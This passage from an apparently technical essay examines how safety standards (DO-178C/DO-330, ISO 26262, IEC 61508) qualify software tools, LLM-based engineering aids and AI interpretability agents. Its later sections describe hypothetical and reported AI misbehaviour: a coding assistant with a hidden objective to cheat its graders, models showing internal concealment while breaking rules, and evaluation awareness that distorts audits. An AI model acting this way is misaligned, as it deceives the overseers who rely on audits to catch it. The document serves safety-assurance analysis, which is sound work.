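- **1a, increased confidence from use.** The team shows that people have already used the tool for the same purpose, in comparable conditions. TÜV SÜD's *ISO 26262 Certificates for Tools*, a 2013 presentation by a testing company, adds that there must be enough data, that the tool's specification must not have changed and that somebody must have collected its known errors systematically.
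- **1b, evaluation of the tool's development process.** Somebody assesses the vendor's process against a suitable national or international standard.
- **1c, validation of the tool.** The team tests whether the tool meets its specified requirements, analyses any errors and examines how the tool reacts to abnormal conditions.
- **1d, development in accordance with a safety standard.** The vendor builds the tool under a standard such as ISO 26262 or DO-178C. No safety standard fully fits the development of tools, so the vendor selects the relevant parts.

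The recommendations depend on both the tool's confidence level and the ASIL. In this table, which TÜV SÜD reproduces from the first edition, "++" means highly recommended and "+" means recommended:

| Method | TCL2: A | B | C | D | TCL3: A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a Confidence from use | ++ | ++ | ++ | + | ++ | ++ | + | + |
| 1b Evaluation of development process | ++ | ++ | ++ | + | ++ | ++ | + | + |
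| 1c Validation | + | + | + | ++ | + | + | ++ | ++ |
| 1d Development to a safety standard | + | + | + | ++ | + | + | ++ | ++ |

Bagnara gives the same ratings from the 2018 edition for TCL3 at ASIL C and D.

The two halves of the table differ only in the columns for ASIL C. In the previous section, dropping the overflow tests moved an analyser from TCL2 to TCL3. At ASIL A, B or D, that move doesn't change the recommended methods, so the wider use affects qualification under the automotive scheme less than the change of class suggests.

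Only method 1c requires someone to run the tool on cases with known answers. Methods 1b and 1d examine how the vendor built the tool, which is indirect evidence about what it misses. Yet at low ASILs the standard rates a good usage record or a vendor audit above a test of the tool, which is odd for a tool that can miss errors. The effort involved may explain this order. TÜV SÜD points out that validation needs a test suite matching the project's uses, and that an audit has to be repeated for new versions, while a usage record may already exist.

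Vendors often do much of this work in advance and have a testing company certify the result. TÜV SÜD promotes such certificates as an alternative to the separate methods, whereas Bagnara calls talk of "certified tools" a marketing hoax. Both have a commercial interest, and they disagree less than these positions suggest. TÜV SÜD says that a certificate is valid only for the certified versions, that the user must follow the manual, and that any use outside the manual needs its own classification. In *Tool Qualification (ISO 26262)*, itemis, another software vendor, likewise says that the company using the tool is responsible for qualifying it.

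### What IEC 61508 requires of T2 and T3 tools

CASS (2016), a checklist for assessors who apply the software part of the 2010 edition, shows how far the demands on T2 tools, such as static analysers, and T3 tools, such as compilers, differ:

| Demand | T2 | T3 |
|---|---|---|
| Justify the choice of tool | Yes | Yes |
| Have documentation that defines the tool's behaviour and any limits on its use | Yes | Yes |
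| Assess how much the project relies on the tool and how it could fail, and take suitable precautions | Yes | Yes |
| Have evidence that the tool conforms to its documentation | No | Yes |
| Keep a record of the tool's validation, with versions, test cases and results | No | Yes |

The precautions can include avoiding known bugs, restricting which functions people use, checking the output or running a second, different tool. So EL-Sayed's complaint that the standard doesn't require an analysis of tool errors is fair for T1 tools but too strong for T2 and T3. However, the assessment concerns failures "that may affect the executable software", and a T2 tool by definition cannot create a fault in that software, so a lenient assessor might accept a very short analysis.

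The missing conformity evidence is the larger gap. Testing the rule checker against its requirements is the central task at TQL-5, yet under IEC 61508 a team could use the same checker on SIL 4 software without testing it. In practice an assessor may ask for more. Under the CASS checklist, support tools of any class are also expected to have either a certificate or a record of reliable use.

The draft third edition narrows this gap. In the 2024 version that EL-Sayed presented, every level of confidence calls for a usage plan and user documentation, and from level 2 upwards the draft highly recommends assessing the tool in the context of its use. Between level 2 and level 3, evidence that the developer specified and verified the tool goes from recommended to highly recommended, while evidence from usage history goes from highly recommended to recommended. An analyser moves from level 2 to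 level 3 if the project has the highest safety impact and the team drops the overflow tests. This change in evidence resembles the step from TQL-5 to TQL-4 in aviation.

### Service history

All three standards allow a team to use a tool's past performance as evidence, but the simplest version of this argument is weak. One of EL-Sayed's examples, for SIL 2 software, justifies using a compiler because it is highly regarded and the developers have used it successfully on many projects. The example gives no count of projects, faults or hours.

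Years of use without complaints are even weaker evidence for a tool that can only miss errors, because its users may have had no way to notice the misses. When a compiler crashes or produces a program that fails its tests, somebody notices and may file a bug report. When a rule checker overlooks a breach, the user sees the same clean report as if there had been no breach. The miss enters the tool's history only if another check later finds the fault and somebody traces it back to the checker.

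DO-330 has a route that partly avoids this problem. Pothon describes a team that first qualifies a tool at TQL-5 for the narrow use and keeps its other checks. While the tool and the later checks are both in use, the checks test the tool on real work. If the team finds over time that some of these checks never detect an error, it can propose to drop them and support the tool's qualification at TQL-4 with the TQL-5 evidence plus the recorded history.

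How much that record proves depends on how many faults there were to find. As in the previous section, *m* is the chance that the analyser misses a fault and *r* the chance that the later tests then miss it too. Of all the faults that either of them finds, the tests alone find the share

*m*(1 − *r*) / (1 − *mr*).

Suppose that over several projects the analyser found 60 real overflows and the tests found no others. The team can then be 95% confident that the analyser misses less than 4.9% of the overflows that either method can detect. If the tests overlook 1 in 5 of the faults that the analyser misses, the analyser's overall miss rate is below about 6%. If they overlook 3 in 5, the limit rises to about 11%.

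If the analyser and the tests both found nothing, even a long record puts no limit on the miss rate, because the programmers may have written no overflows. A team using this route should therefore record the faults the tool catches as well as the later checks that find nothing. It also needs an estimate of *r*, because a poor test may find nothing even when faults remain.

### Tools that qualify other tools

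A team that runs thousands of test cases will want a script to compare the checker's reports with the expected answers. But a faulty script could print "pass" when the checker has missed a breach, and the team might then qualify a defective checker.

DO-330 covers this in its rules for the tool's own life cycle. Pothon explains that the second tool needs the same level as the tool under qualification if it could insert an error into that tool, and TQL-5 if it could only fail to detect one. Criterion 2 doesn't apply at this second layer, so the level stays at TQL-5 even if the team uses the script's results to justify cutting other work.

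This prevents an endless chain of qualifications, because a team can qualify a TQL-5 tool with tests whose answers people have worked out by hand. The rule belongs to the planning objectives that don't apply at TQL-5, so it mainly concerns tools at higher levels. A team with a TQL-5 checker still has good reason to examine its comparison script. Bagnara recommends that vendors supply test machinery as readable source code and let users repeat any single test without the kit.

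### Evidence on whether qualification works

NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* describes a feasibility study from 2014 to 2016 that simulated the qualification of two tools: Java PathFinder, which explores a program's possible states, and CodeHawk, an engine for static analysers. The study also assessed theoretical problems that could make such tools' results unsound. A complete package of qualification evidence doesn't show how many errors a tool will miss.

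A more direct test is to run tools on cases their developers haven't seen. In a study for the FAA, researchers wrote a prototype test suite for coverage tools and found anomalies in all three tools they ran it on. Part of the difficulty was that they first had to settle definitions, such as what counts as a Boolean operator and how to treat a condition that occurs twice in one expression. A tool can pass its tests even when both use a different definition from the regulator's.

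*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen et al., 2011) describes the best-known experiment of this kind. The researchers built Csmith, which generates random C programs and avoids code whose meaning the C standard leaves open, so every correct compiler should produce a program that prints the same result. They compiled each program with several compilers, or with one compiler at several optimisation settings, and compared the outputs. If one output differed from the rest, the compiler had probably produced wrong code in that case. This let them test compilers on a huge number of programs without working out the correct outputs by hand.

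Over three years the researchers reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two of the most widely used compilers. Every compiler they tested, including commercial ones, crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. GCC and LLVM already had large test suites, and adding 10,000 random programs to them hardly increased the share of the compilers' code that the tests ran. The existing tests had already run most of the lines that the new programs reached, but without the combinations of inputs that triggered the bugs.

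One compiler, CompCert, did much better. Its developers have proved mathematically that its central parts preserve the meaning of the program. Csmith found errors in earlier versions, but only in parts that the proof didn't cover. In the version then under development, Csmith found no incorrectly compiled code after about six years of processor time. This is evidence that the way developers build a tool can greatly reduce its faults, but it gives much less support to method 1b, where an auditor checks that a vendor followed an ordinary development process.

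The Csmith results weaken any argument that rests only on wide use or on a fixed test suite. They don't give an error rate for normal work, because random programs are unlike the code engineers write. A safety project may also switch off the optimisations where many of the bugs were, and it tests the compiled program anyway. Most of these bugs also make the compiler insert errors rather than miss them. Cuoq, Monate and colleagues (2012), in *Testing Static Analyzers with Randomly Generated Programs*, ran Csmith's programs through Frama-C, an analysis platform for C, and found bugs there too.

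In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code Analyzers for Vulnerability Detection*, Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner (2022) ran six static analysers, including Cppcheck, on 27 open-source programs with 192 known security vulnerabilities. The best analyser missed 47%. Combining several analysers found 21 to 34 percentage points more of the vulnerabilities than a single tool, depending on what counted as a detection, but it also flagged about 15 percentage points more of the programs' functions as suspicious.

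Habib and Pradel (2018), in *How Many of All Bugs Do We Find?*, tested three analysers on 594 real bugs from 15 Java projects. They checked by hand whether each relevant warning pointed to the bug. Together, the tools found 27 of the bugs and missed more than 95%.

These rates are much higher than a qualified rule checker's should be, for two reasons. First, both studies used faults that had survived until somebody reported or fixed them. If developers had already removed the faults that analysers find easily, the samples contain too many hard ones. Second, the tools had a far broader task than a rule checker has. Many of the Java bugs were errors in a program's logic, which a tool cannot recognise without information about the program's purpose. A rule checker can decide whether a header name contains a backslash in any file it can read, so a miss there is a bug in the checker. But no tool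 can correctly detect recursion through pointers or arithmetic overflow in all possible code, so it must sometimes miss a fault, raise a false alarm or report an inconclusive result.

A clean result from a qualified checker therefore deserves more trust for some rules than for others, even though all of them have the same TQL. The two studies show that a tool's miss rate depends heavily on what its operational requirements cover. A tool can report backslashes in header names almost perfectly, but the best of six tools failed nearly half the time at reporting security vulnerabilities. Neither study compared qualified with unqualified tools, so they don't show whether qualification lowers the miss rate.

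## Current rules and proposals for engineering tools built on language models

Engineers on safety-critical projects have started to use language models to write requirements, code and tests, and to review work by people or other tools. The current editions of DO-178C, ISO 26262 and IEC 61508 predate this practice, and regulators and standards committees are still deciding how to treat language models. Engineers disagree about whether a team can qualify one.

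A rule that works for models that write code can fail for models that review engineering work. A team can read, compile and test generated code, but the most harmful fault in a review is a problem the model misses, which doesn't appear in its output. Suppose a language model reviews 400 requirements for a car's automatic braking system and flags 12 as unclear or contradictory. The model doesn't report that no requirement covers what the brakes should do if the radar fails during braking, so an engineer who checks only the 12 flagged requirements won't learn of this gap.

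Generated tests can hide faults too. *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs* (Seres, 2025), a presentation from the software company Astra Labs, gives the example of a test for a function that converts a sensor reading into a temperature. A useful test would compare the function's answer with a value worked out separately, but the language model wrote one that gets its expected value by calling the same function. The two values always agree, so the test passes even if the conversion is wrong. An engineer who reads this test can see the problem, whereas nothing in the braking review points to the missing requirement.

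### EASA's position on AI-based tools

In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) writes that tools may need no qualification if their outputs are "fully and independently verified". The paper adds that an organisation that relies on an output in a safety-related activity without such verification should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

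This is close to the existing threshold in DO-178C, but it covers more kinds of work. It applies to AI-based tools used by any "approved organisation", which in European aviation includes maintenance companies as well as manufacturers. EASA wants each area of aviation to have its own risk-based filter for deciding which tools need qualification. EASA offers the paper as a contribution to international discussion rather than a rule, and it doesn't define levels or list the evidence a team would need.

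Whether a reviewing tool needs qualification depends largely on what "fully" means. The engineer in the braking example verified the 12 findings but not the implication that nothing else was wrong. To verify that, somebody would have to search all 400 requirements for gaps, just as a team using a rule checker under DO-178C would have to review the code by hand. If "fully" includes that search, the model needs qualification as soon as the team counts the review as done. A team that read "output" as the written findings alone would wrongly conclude that it had met EASA's condition. EASA warns that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

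EASA's more detailed guidance mostly concerns AI used in aircraft or air operations. On 3 June 2026 it published Proposed Issue 03 of its AI concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. EASA's announcement of the draft (2026) listed reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation among the additions and did not mention engineering tools. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the draft's opening chapters, reports that the draft isn't binding and that it allows off-the-shelf language models only under strict limits on how critical their task is.

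Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, presented in November 2025, shows AI-based tools as a separate strand of work from the concept paper and the rulemaking on AI trustworthiness. All three belong to a phase that runs until 2027. However, ELISA's *AI-based Tooling*, a set of slides from a project on Linux in safety-critical systems, refers engineers to Issue 03 of the concept paper, so a team should check the final version of that issue for anything on tools.

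EASA's earlier concept papers included an objective on tools, but it concerned the software that trains a model for use in an aircraft. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, explain that applicants must identify this training environment and must qualify it if they claim certification credit for it. EASA prefers applicants to rely on it as little as possible and concentrate on the trained model.

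The FAA decides on new uses of AI one project at a time, in documents known as issue papers. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe one such project, a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins deliberately chose a function at Level D, the least demanding level, and submitted a description of the network's intended use, its training and its test results. The FAA then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the airworthiness rules. The network is part of the aircraft's software, not an engineering tool, but a US team using a language model as a reviewer could presumably propose its evidence in the same way.

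### International standards in preparation

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, describes the risks of AI in functional safety and the methods available for managing them. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reproduces it unchanged. According to the report, mature functional-safety standards don't cover AI, and some forbid it. The report includes an example scheme that classifies AI on two scales, how a project uses it and how well existing methods can deal with it.

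The first scale has six usage levels:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Automated decisions |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system | Possible |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, for example for diagnostics | Not possible |
| B1 | Used only during development, for example as an offline support tool | Possible in the finished function |
| B2 | Used only during development | Not possible in the finished function |
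| C | Outside the safety function, but may affect it indirectly | Not a factor |
| D | Outside the safety function and isolated so that it cannot affect it | Not a factor |

Engineering tools fall under usage level B1 or B2, depending on the function under development. Automatic braking acts without waiting for the driver, so a language model that helps to develop it is B1. If the finished system could only show the driver a warning, the same model would be B2. The level does not depend on whether the tool can insert errors or only miss them, or on whether anybody checks its output. A model that writes the braking code and a model that reviews the braking requirements would therefore both be B1.

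The second scale has three technology classes. In Class I, engineers can develop and review the technology under existing functional-safety standards. In Class II, those standards aren't sufficient, but engineers can identify additional methods that cover what the standards lack. In Class III, engineers can't identify such methods. One tool can contain parts from different classes. According to the report, ordinary software libraries will probably be Class I and deep-learning models Class II or III, so the program that feeds requirements to a language model could be Class I even though the model is not.

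The report identifies no suitable set of properties and methods for Class III at any usage level except D. The braking reviewer is in Class II only if the team has some method of showing that the model notices missing requirements. Otherwise it belongs in Class III, and the report gives no way to justify relying on it. This is sensible for a tool that can fail silently, but the team has to find the method itself.

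ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification with the same title as TR 5469, is in preparation and will contain requirements. The scope of TR 5469 includes AI that engineers use to "design and develop" safety-related functions. *Artificial intelligence*, the entry for Part 1 of the new specification from the German standards body DIN, has "design, develop and verify", which explicitly includes tools that check other people's work. ELISA's slides also list an Appendix C in the draft, on AI tool classification and qualification. Judging by its title, the appendix should cover both steps of the existing procedures, which are deciding how much evidence a tool needs and producing that evidence.

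The specification is still a draft. Voting and comments on the committee draft of Part 3, which contains examples, closed on 11 April 2026, according to its ISO/IEC entry, *Artificial intelligence*. A team can use the appendix to see what the committee is considering, but it may change before publication.

Aviation has a separate draft, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE International, a US-based standards body, calls ARP6983. Consultation on it ran until mid-September 2025. In slides from August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) describe its subject as aeronautical systems and equipment "implemented with machine learning" and give a target date of June 2026, but EUROCAE lists 31 December 2026, and ELISA's slides also give the end of 2026. The draft's title suggests that it covers products that contain machine learning, so it may not settle how to qualify a language model that engineers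 use as a tool.

### Requiring a human check

*AI-Based Tooling* (Charrier, 2026) argues that engineers who use AI tools need a human in the loop until the qualification standard changes. Charrier, who works for the software company Wind River, presented this view at an ELISA workshop in London in June 2026. Nine months earlier, Seres had reached a similar conclusion, calling qualification under DO-330 "currently not feasible for LLMs". If a tool can't be qualified, Seres argues, a team must be able to trace all AI-generated material and record whether somebody has reviewed it. Astra Labs sells a product for this kind of tracking.

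Charrier mainly objects that a language model's results are probabilistic, while qualification assumes that a tool behaves predictably. Charrier also asks how the model was trained, whether anyone can explain its decisions, and whether a team can estimate the model's false alarms and missed errors.

These last three concerns go beyond what DO-330 requires of a rule checker, which a team can qualify at TQL-5 as a black box without estimating its miss rate. Charrier's concerns are still reasonable, because this leniency is easier to justify for a rule checker than for a language model. A rule about backslashes in header names is precise enough for somebody to write tests for each awkward case, but nobody can list every way in which a set of requirements might be incomplete. Otten, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Systems Engineering*, also warn that small changes to a prompt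 can change a language model's output substantially, often in unintuitive ways. A model that passes a test on one set of requirements may therefore fail on a similar set.

Neither Charrier nor Seres describes an attempt to qualify a language model, so their conclusion is a judgement about the evidence DO-330 expects. Using a better model doesn't automatically resolve the objection, since a team still has to show how well the model performs on the task in question.

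A human check works well for output that people can inspect. A programmer can read generated code, and a careful reviewer would notice that the temperature test compares a function with itself. In the braking review, the value of the check depends on what the engineer reads. An engineer who reads only the 12 findings won't discover the missing requirement. If the engineer instead reviews all 400 requirements as though the model had never run, the team doesn't have to rely on the model to have found every problem, but it also saves no work. The model can still be worth using as an extra reviewer.

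Even that arrangement can go wrong if the model's report makes people less careful. EASA notes that people may trust an AI system too much or too little, and Otten and colleagues warn that engineers may accept a model's output without enough verification. As an invented example, suppose a human reviewer alone misses 20% of the gaps in a set of requirements, and the model misses 30%. If the reviewer works just as carefully after seeing the model's report, and their misses are independent, together they miss 0.3 × 0.2, or 6%. If the reviewer relaxes and overlooks more than two thirds of the gaps that the model missed, together they miss more than 20%, which is more than the reviewer would miss alone. A team could guard against this by having people finish their own review before they see the model's.

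### Surrounding AI tools with conventional checks

*An AI-Based Toolchain Vision for Developing Safety Critical and Compliant Systems* (Slotosch, 2025), a paper for the Safety-Critical Systems Symposium 2026, proposes a set of connected tools for developing car software under ISO 26262 with as little human work as possible. AI tools would design the software architecture, write code and test cases, and carry out reviews, leaving only a few human interventions. The team would classify every AI tool and check its output with conventional measures, such as static analysis and code coverage. Slotosch calls the concept primarily theoretical and has no practical experience of implementing it.

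Such checks could make qualification of AI tools unnecessary under ISO 26262, as they did for ten conventional tools in the earlier study by Slotosch and colleagues. The argument is plausible for generated code because the compiler rejects some errors, static analysis finds others, and tests with independent expected values can catch many of the rest.

The conventional checks are less effective for generated tests. The circular temperature test runs the conversion function, so a coverage tool marks that code as covered, even though the test could never find a fault in it. To catch this, the team could put an error into the function and see whether the test fails.

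Static analysis and coverage help even less with the braking review, because they weren't designed to judge whether the requirements are complete. If no requirement covers a radar failure, the programmers may write no code for it, leaving no code for static analysis to examine. Nobody will write a test for it either, so the tests can pass and cover every line of the existing code while the system still lacks a response to the failure.

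An honest classification would reveal the problem. The reviewer can fail to detect an error, so its tool impact is TI2. Unless another activity, such as a separate hazard analysis, looks for missing requirements, the reviewer's error detection rating is TD3 and its confidence level is TCL3. The team must then qualify the language model or add an effective check, which may well be a human review. Slotosch's approach can therefore reduce human work on code, but it still requires evidence about an AI reviewer.

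### Grading tools by autonomy, impact and visibility

Other proposals grade each use of a language model by how independently it works and how much harm its mistakes could do. The framework that Otten and colleagues developed at the FZI research centre in Germany has four autonomy levels:

- **Level 0, assisted:** the model improves what a person has provided and makes no decisions.
- **Level 1, guided:** the model makes suggestions, and a person approves each one.
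- **Level 2, supervised:** the model carries out a task while a person monitors it and can intervene.
- **Level 3, fully automated:** people use the output without further supervision.

The team also rates the impact of a wrong output as low, medium or high. The two ratings together determine whether the risk is minimal, low, medium or high, and the recommended precautions increase with the risk. A minimal-risk use needs only ordinary quality management and a person to check that the output is plausible. A high-risk use needs comprehensive validation, a fallback and an assurance process similar to a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough.

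One of the framework's two worked examples is a requirements checker much like the one in the braking example. It looks for requirements that are incomplete, inconsistent or unclear, and suggests better wording. Otten and colleagues place it at autonomy level 1 with medium impact, which gives low risk. They reason that because the user must approve every change, potential deviations "are detected immediately".

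That is true of bad suggestions but not of missing ones, which the user never sees. In the other worked example, people with little legal knowledge describe a situation and a language model decides whether a particular law applies. Otten and colleagues rate this as high risk, partly because the model may fail to recognise that the law applies and the users can't tell. The requirements checker can fail in the same way. Its user may have the expertise to find a missing requirement, but has no reason to look for one if the team treats the review as complete.

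A team could fix the rating by grading the model's suggestions separately from the cases where it flags nothing. The suggestions belong at level 1 because a person approves each one. If nobody examines the requirements that the model did not flag, those cases are effectively at level 3. With the same impact, their risk would then be higher than that of the suggestions, and the team would have to validate the model's ability to find gaps before relying on it.

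The framework misses this distinction because it draws on ISO 26262's rules for rating vehicle hazards rather than its rules for tools. Otten and colleagues compare impact with severity and autonomy with controllability, two of the factors in the hazard rules. The tool rules use tool impact and tool error detection instead. Human control over a tool's actions is a poor substitute for error detection when the error is a failure to act. Otten and colleagues also leave a method for measuring how well a model performs to future work.

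*Culture Clashes* (Thomas and Wagner, 2026), a paper for an SAE conference that April, grades uses of language models by autonomy, impact and "artifact observability". If observability means how easily people can see faults in the model's output, it is closer than autonomy to the error detection rating in ISO 26262. It would distinguish generated code, which people can read and run, from a review that may have left something out.

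The result still depends on what the team treats as the artifact. A report with 12 short findings is easy to check, so a team that rates the report would give the braking reviewer a good score. But the report does not mention the missing requirement, and the team might learn of it only from a later hazard analysis or a radar failure on the road. For a reviewing tool, the team should rate its own chance of noticing a missing finding, and give the tool the worst score if no other activity would reveal one.

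## Classifying an interpretability agent under the three schemes

A developer can apply the classification rules in DO-178C, ISO 26262 and IEC 61508 to AI interpreters by analogy, although the standards don't cover them. The subject model takes the place of the aircraft or car software, and its weights replace the executable code.

Suppose a company is about to release a coding assistant. During training the assistant has acquired a hidden objective, which is to get high scores from whoever grades its work, by cheating if necessary. The company plans three audits before release: one by an AI interpreter, a round of behavioural tests, and an investigation by human researchers. The class of the interpreter depends on what the company does with its results:

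| Use of the interpreter | DO-178C, Level A | ISO 26262, ASIL D | IEC 61508 (2010), SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leads:** it suggests what to investigate, and a person re-tests each suggestion | No qualification | TI1, any TD: TCL1 | T2 |
| **Labels:** it describes internal features, and nobody re-checks the descriptions | Criterion 3: TQL-5 | TI2, TD3: TCL3 | T2 |
| **One audit:** "nothing found" counts as one of the three audits | Criterion 3: TQL-5 | TI2, TD2: TCL2 | T2 |
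| **Replacement:** "nothing found" justifies dropping the other audits, or releasing the model without them | Criterion 2: TQL-4 | TI2, TD3: TCL3 | T2 |
| **Retraining:** the company uses the findings to retrain the assistant | Criterion 1: TQL-1 | TI2, TD3: TCL3 | T3 |

### Reasons for the classifications

**Leads.** The company claims no credit for the interpreter's work, and the Forum for Aeronautical Software confirms that a tool needs no qualification if nobody uses it to show compliance with an objective. Under ISO 26262, Slotosch and colleagues accept TI1 for a tool that sends no data to the safety-related parts of the product and plays no part in a verification step. Both classifications hold only if the researchers search as widely as they would have without the interpreter. If they stop after following up its ten leads, they are relying on it to have found everything, and this becomes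 the one-audit use.

Suppose one feature is active when the assistant reads about software testing and also when it plans to fake a test result. The interpreter labels the feature "software testing", so a reviewer who searches the labels for signs of deception skips it. Criterion 3 applies because this is a missed error and the company claims credit only for the labelling. The detection rating is TD3 because the wrong label misleads the people who might otherwise have found the problem. The result is TCL3, which isn't unusual for a testing tool. Reactive Systems' *Tool Classification* generally puts the firm's own product, Reactis, at TCL3, because in most uses at least one possible error rates TD3.

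If the interpreter's verdict replaces one required audit and nothing else, criterion 3 applies again. TD2 is a generous rating here, since it means medium confidence that the behavioural tests or the researchers would catch a hidden objective that the interpreter missed. A company with no evidence about how often they would catch one should choose TD3, which gives TCL3.

**Replacement.** The interpreter fails to detect the same objectives as before, but the company has removed the audits that might have caught them. Criterion 2 addresses this situation, and the detection rating is TD3 because no other audit remains.

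**Retraining.** Suppose the interpreter finds a feature that makes the assistant admit its failures, but mistakes it for one that makes the assistant cheat. The company trains the feature away and the assistant becomes less honest, so the interpreter has inserted an error. Criterion 1 arguably doesn't strictly fit, because the interpreter's output is a written finding that never becomes part of the product. But if a training program acts on the findings automatically, it makes sense to treat the program and the interpreter as one tool whose output is the new weights. IEC 61508's T3 class fits more clearly, because in EL-Sayed's summary it covers output that contributes "directly or indirectly" to the executable code, including its data. As with a compiler, the aviation rules would waive qualification if the company fully and independently verified the retrained assistant. The table assumes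 that it doesn't.

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 puts the first four uses in the same class, but the 2024 draft of the third edition separates some of them. At the highest safety impact, labels and replacement need confidence level 3, and retraining needs level 4 if nobody tests the result. Using the interpreter as one of three audits needs only level 1, because the draft gives its best detection rating to any check on the tool's direct input. The other two audits would earn that rating by examining the same assistant as the interpreter, even if they were bad at finding hidden objectives.

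### Why the table assumes the highest integrity level

The AI industry has no agreed scale for the severity of a frontier model's failures, so the table uses the top level of each standard. In aviation, the level depends on the worst effect a failure could have on the aircraft. *Dissimilar tools* (Pothon, 2015) reproduces the scale, which assigns Level A to software whose failure could be catastrophic, and Levels B, C and D to software whose failure could be hazardous, major or minor. Engineers can judge this because they know what the software does and which aircraft it is for. But the coding assistant's users decide what it writes, which might be a school timetable in one conversation and part of a payment system in the next.

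A software level in aviation grades how severe an outcome could be. AI companies have their own scales, but these measure other things. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Opus 5.5 grades capability with CB-1, the ability to help make known chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2, the ability to help make new ones. It also rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", which grades how likely one very severe outcome is.

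The choice of level affects only two rows of the table, retraining and replacement. TCLs and T classes don't depend on the integrity level, and criterion 3 leads to TQL-5 at every software level. At Level C, retraining would fall from TQL-1 to TQL-3, and replacement would fall from TQL-4 to TQL-5. A company that could pick its own level could therefore release a model based only on the interpreter's verdict, with the lightest grade of evidence.

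### TQL-5 is open to an interpreter, but TQL-4 is not

At TQL-5, the company using the interpreter can supply all the evidence. It would specify which kinds of hidden objective the interpreter must report and in which kinds of model, test the interpreter on cases with known answers, and analyse its known weaknesses. The company would not need records of how the language model inside the interpreter was built. The rules therefore allow a company to seek TQL-5 for an interpreter that labels features or provides one audit among several.

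An interpreter might still fail. Its tests have to be convincing, and its answers may vary from run to run. Seres and Charrier doubt that a team can qualify a language model at all, and they may be right in practice. But at this grade the obstacle is the quality of the tests, which a company can work on.

TQL-4 also requires a full description of the tool's functions and architecture. Engineers could write this for the ordinary program that runs the interpreter's experiments and stores the results, but not for the language model, because its abilities emerged from training and nobody has a complete list of them. DO-330 lets users of a commercial tool supply records that the vendor lacks, but here neither the user nor the vendor has the information.

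Pothon explains that DO-330 allows a company to qualify only the functions it needs if some mechanism, such as separate memory, prevents the other functions from affecting them. A language model uses the same weights to judge whether a feature looks deceptive and to write poetry, so its functions can't be separated and this option doesn't solve the problem. The condition applies only to tools with functions above TQL-5, so it doesn't prevent qualification at TQL-5, the lightest grade.

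Service history, described earlier, is one of two remaining indirect routes to the wider credit. For an interpreter, a useful record must include models that really had hidden objectives, and a company rarely knows which of its models have them.

Pothon suggests the other route, using two dissimilar tools at TQL-5 in place of one at TQL-4. This is a personal view, and the industry's user group discussed the idea without reaching agreement. The tools must not share components such as code libraries, so two interpreters that run on the same language model would fail. Pothon also holds that combining unqualified tools, however many, does not produce a qualified one.

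DO-330 also has guidance on when a team may propose a lower TQL. Pothon lists two considerations, the significance of the credit and the likelihood that other activities would have detected the same errors. Both count against a lower TQL if a company wants to release a model on the interpreter's verdict alone.

The car standard has no equivalent barrier. At ASIL D, it highly recommends validating tools classified as TCL2 or TCL3, and a company could try to validate the agent for the replacement use without describing everything the language model can do.

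IEC 61508 is stricter about T2 tools than the label suggests. A guide for assessors from The 61508 Association (2023) calls for every T2 tool to have a specification that lets people fully understand its behaviour and the implications of using it. A strict assessor could therefore reject even a language model that only suggests leads, though a lenient one might accept a document that describes the interpreter's job and its known limits.

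### The role of interpretability findings in release decisions today

The AI company Anthropic used this kind of evidence in its audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before deployment. Its *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes the method, in which one copy of a model turns an activation into a written description and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. The descriptions sometimes contain invented details, so researchers look for recurring themes and try to corroborate a finding independently before fully trusting it, which is close to the leads use.

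Other findings go into published scores. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes a check on Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, reported in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored how far the model's awareness of being tested had shaped its actions. The score was 6 or more out of 10 in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. This resembles the labels use, but Anthropic used the scores to qualify its confidence in the audit and did not drop it. The essay criticises the card for giving little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without one, a reader can't tell how much to discount the audit.

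Other evidence has affected Anthropic's decisions and risk ratings more visibly than interpretability has. *Section 4a*, a third-party summary of the system card for Mythos Preview, reports that interpretability tools regularly showed internal signs of concealment while the model was breaking rules, even when its written reasoning showed none. Anthropic decided against general release, but gave the large increase in the model's capabilities as its reason. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

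A clean interpretability result therefore seems to count as one part of a larger assessment. None of these decisions rested on an interpreter's verdict alone, so the one-audit row describes this company's current practice better than the replacement row. That practice could change, though. *Section 4a* also describes a new 24-hour window for alignment testing before Anthropic's own staff could use Mythos Preview as an agent. A company with only a day has little time to re-test what an interpreter reports, and it may rely on a quick verdict more than anybody intended.

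### Are hidden faults rare?

A tool that can only miss errors gets lighter treatment because it does harm only if the product already contains a fault and the remaining checks also miss it. This makes sense if *p*, the chance of such a fault, and *r*, the chance that the remaining checks miss it too, are both small.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a similar structure. It argues on four grounds that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Three concern *p*: experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, and the processes that produced the current models. The fourth, the alignment assessment, is an argument that the company's checks would probably have found such a fault.

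This is a reasonable case for a small *p*, but a weaker one than engineers have for ordinary code. Two of the four grounds support only the conclusion "somewhat unlikely". The grounds also overlap, because the clean history of earlier models is evidence of a low fault rate only if the audits of those models could have found a hidden objective.

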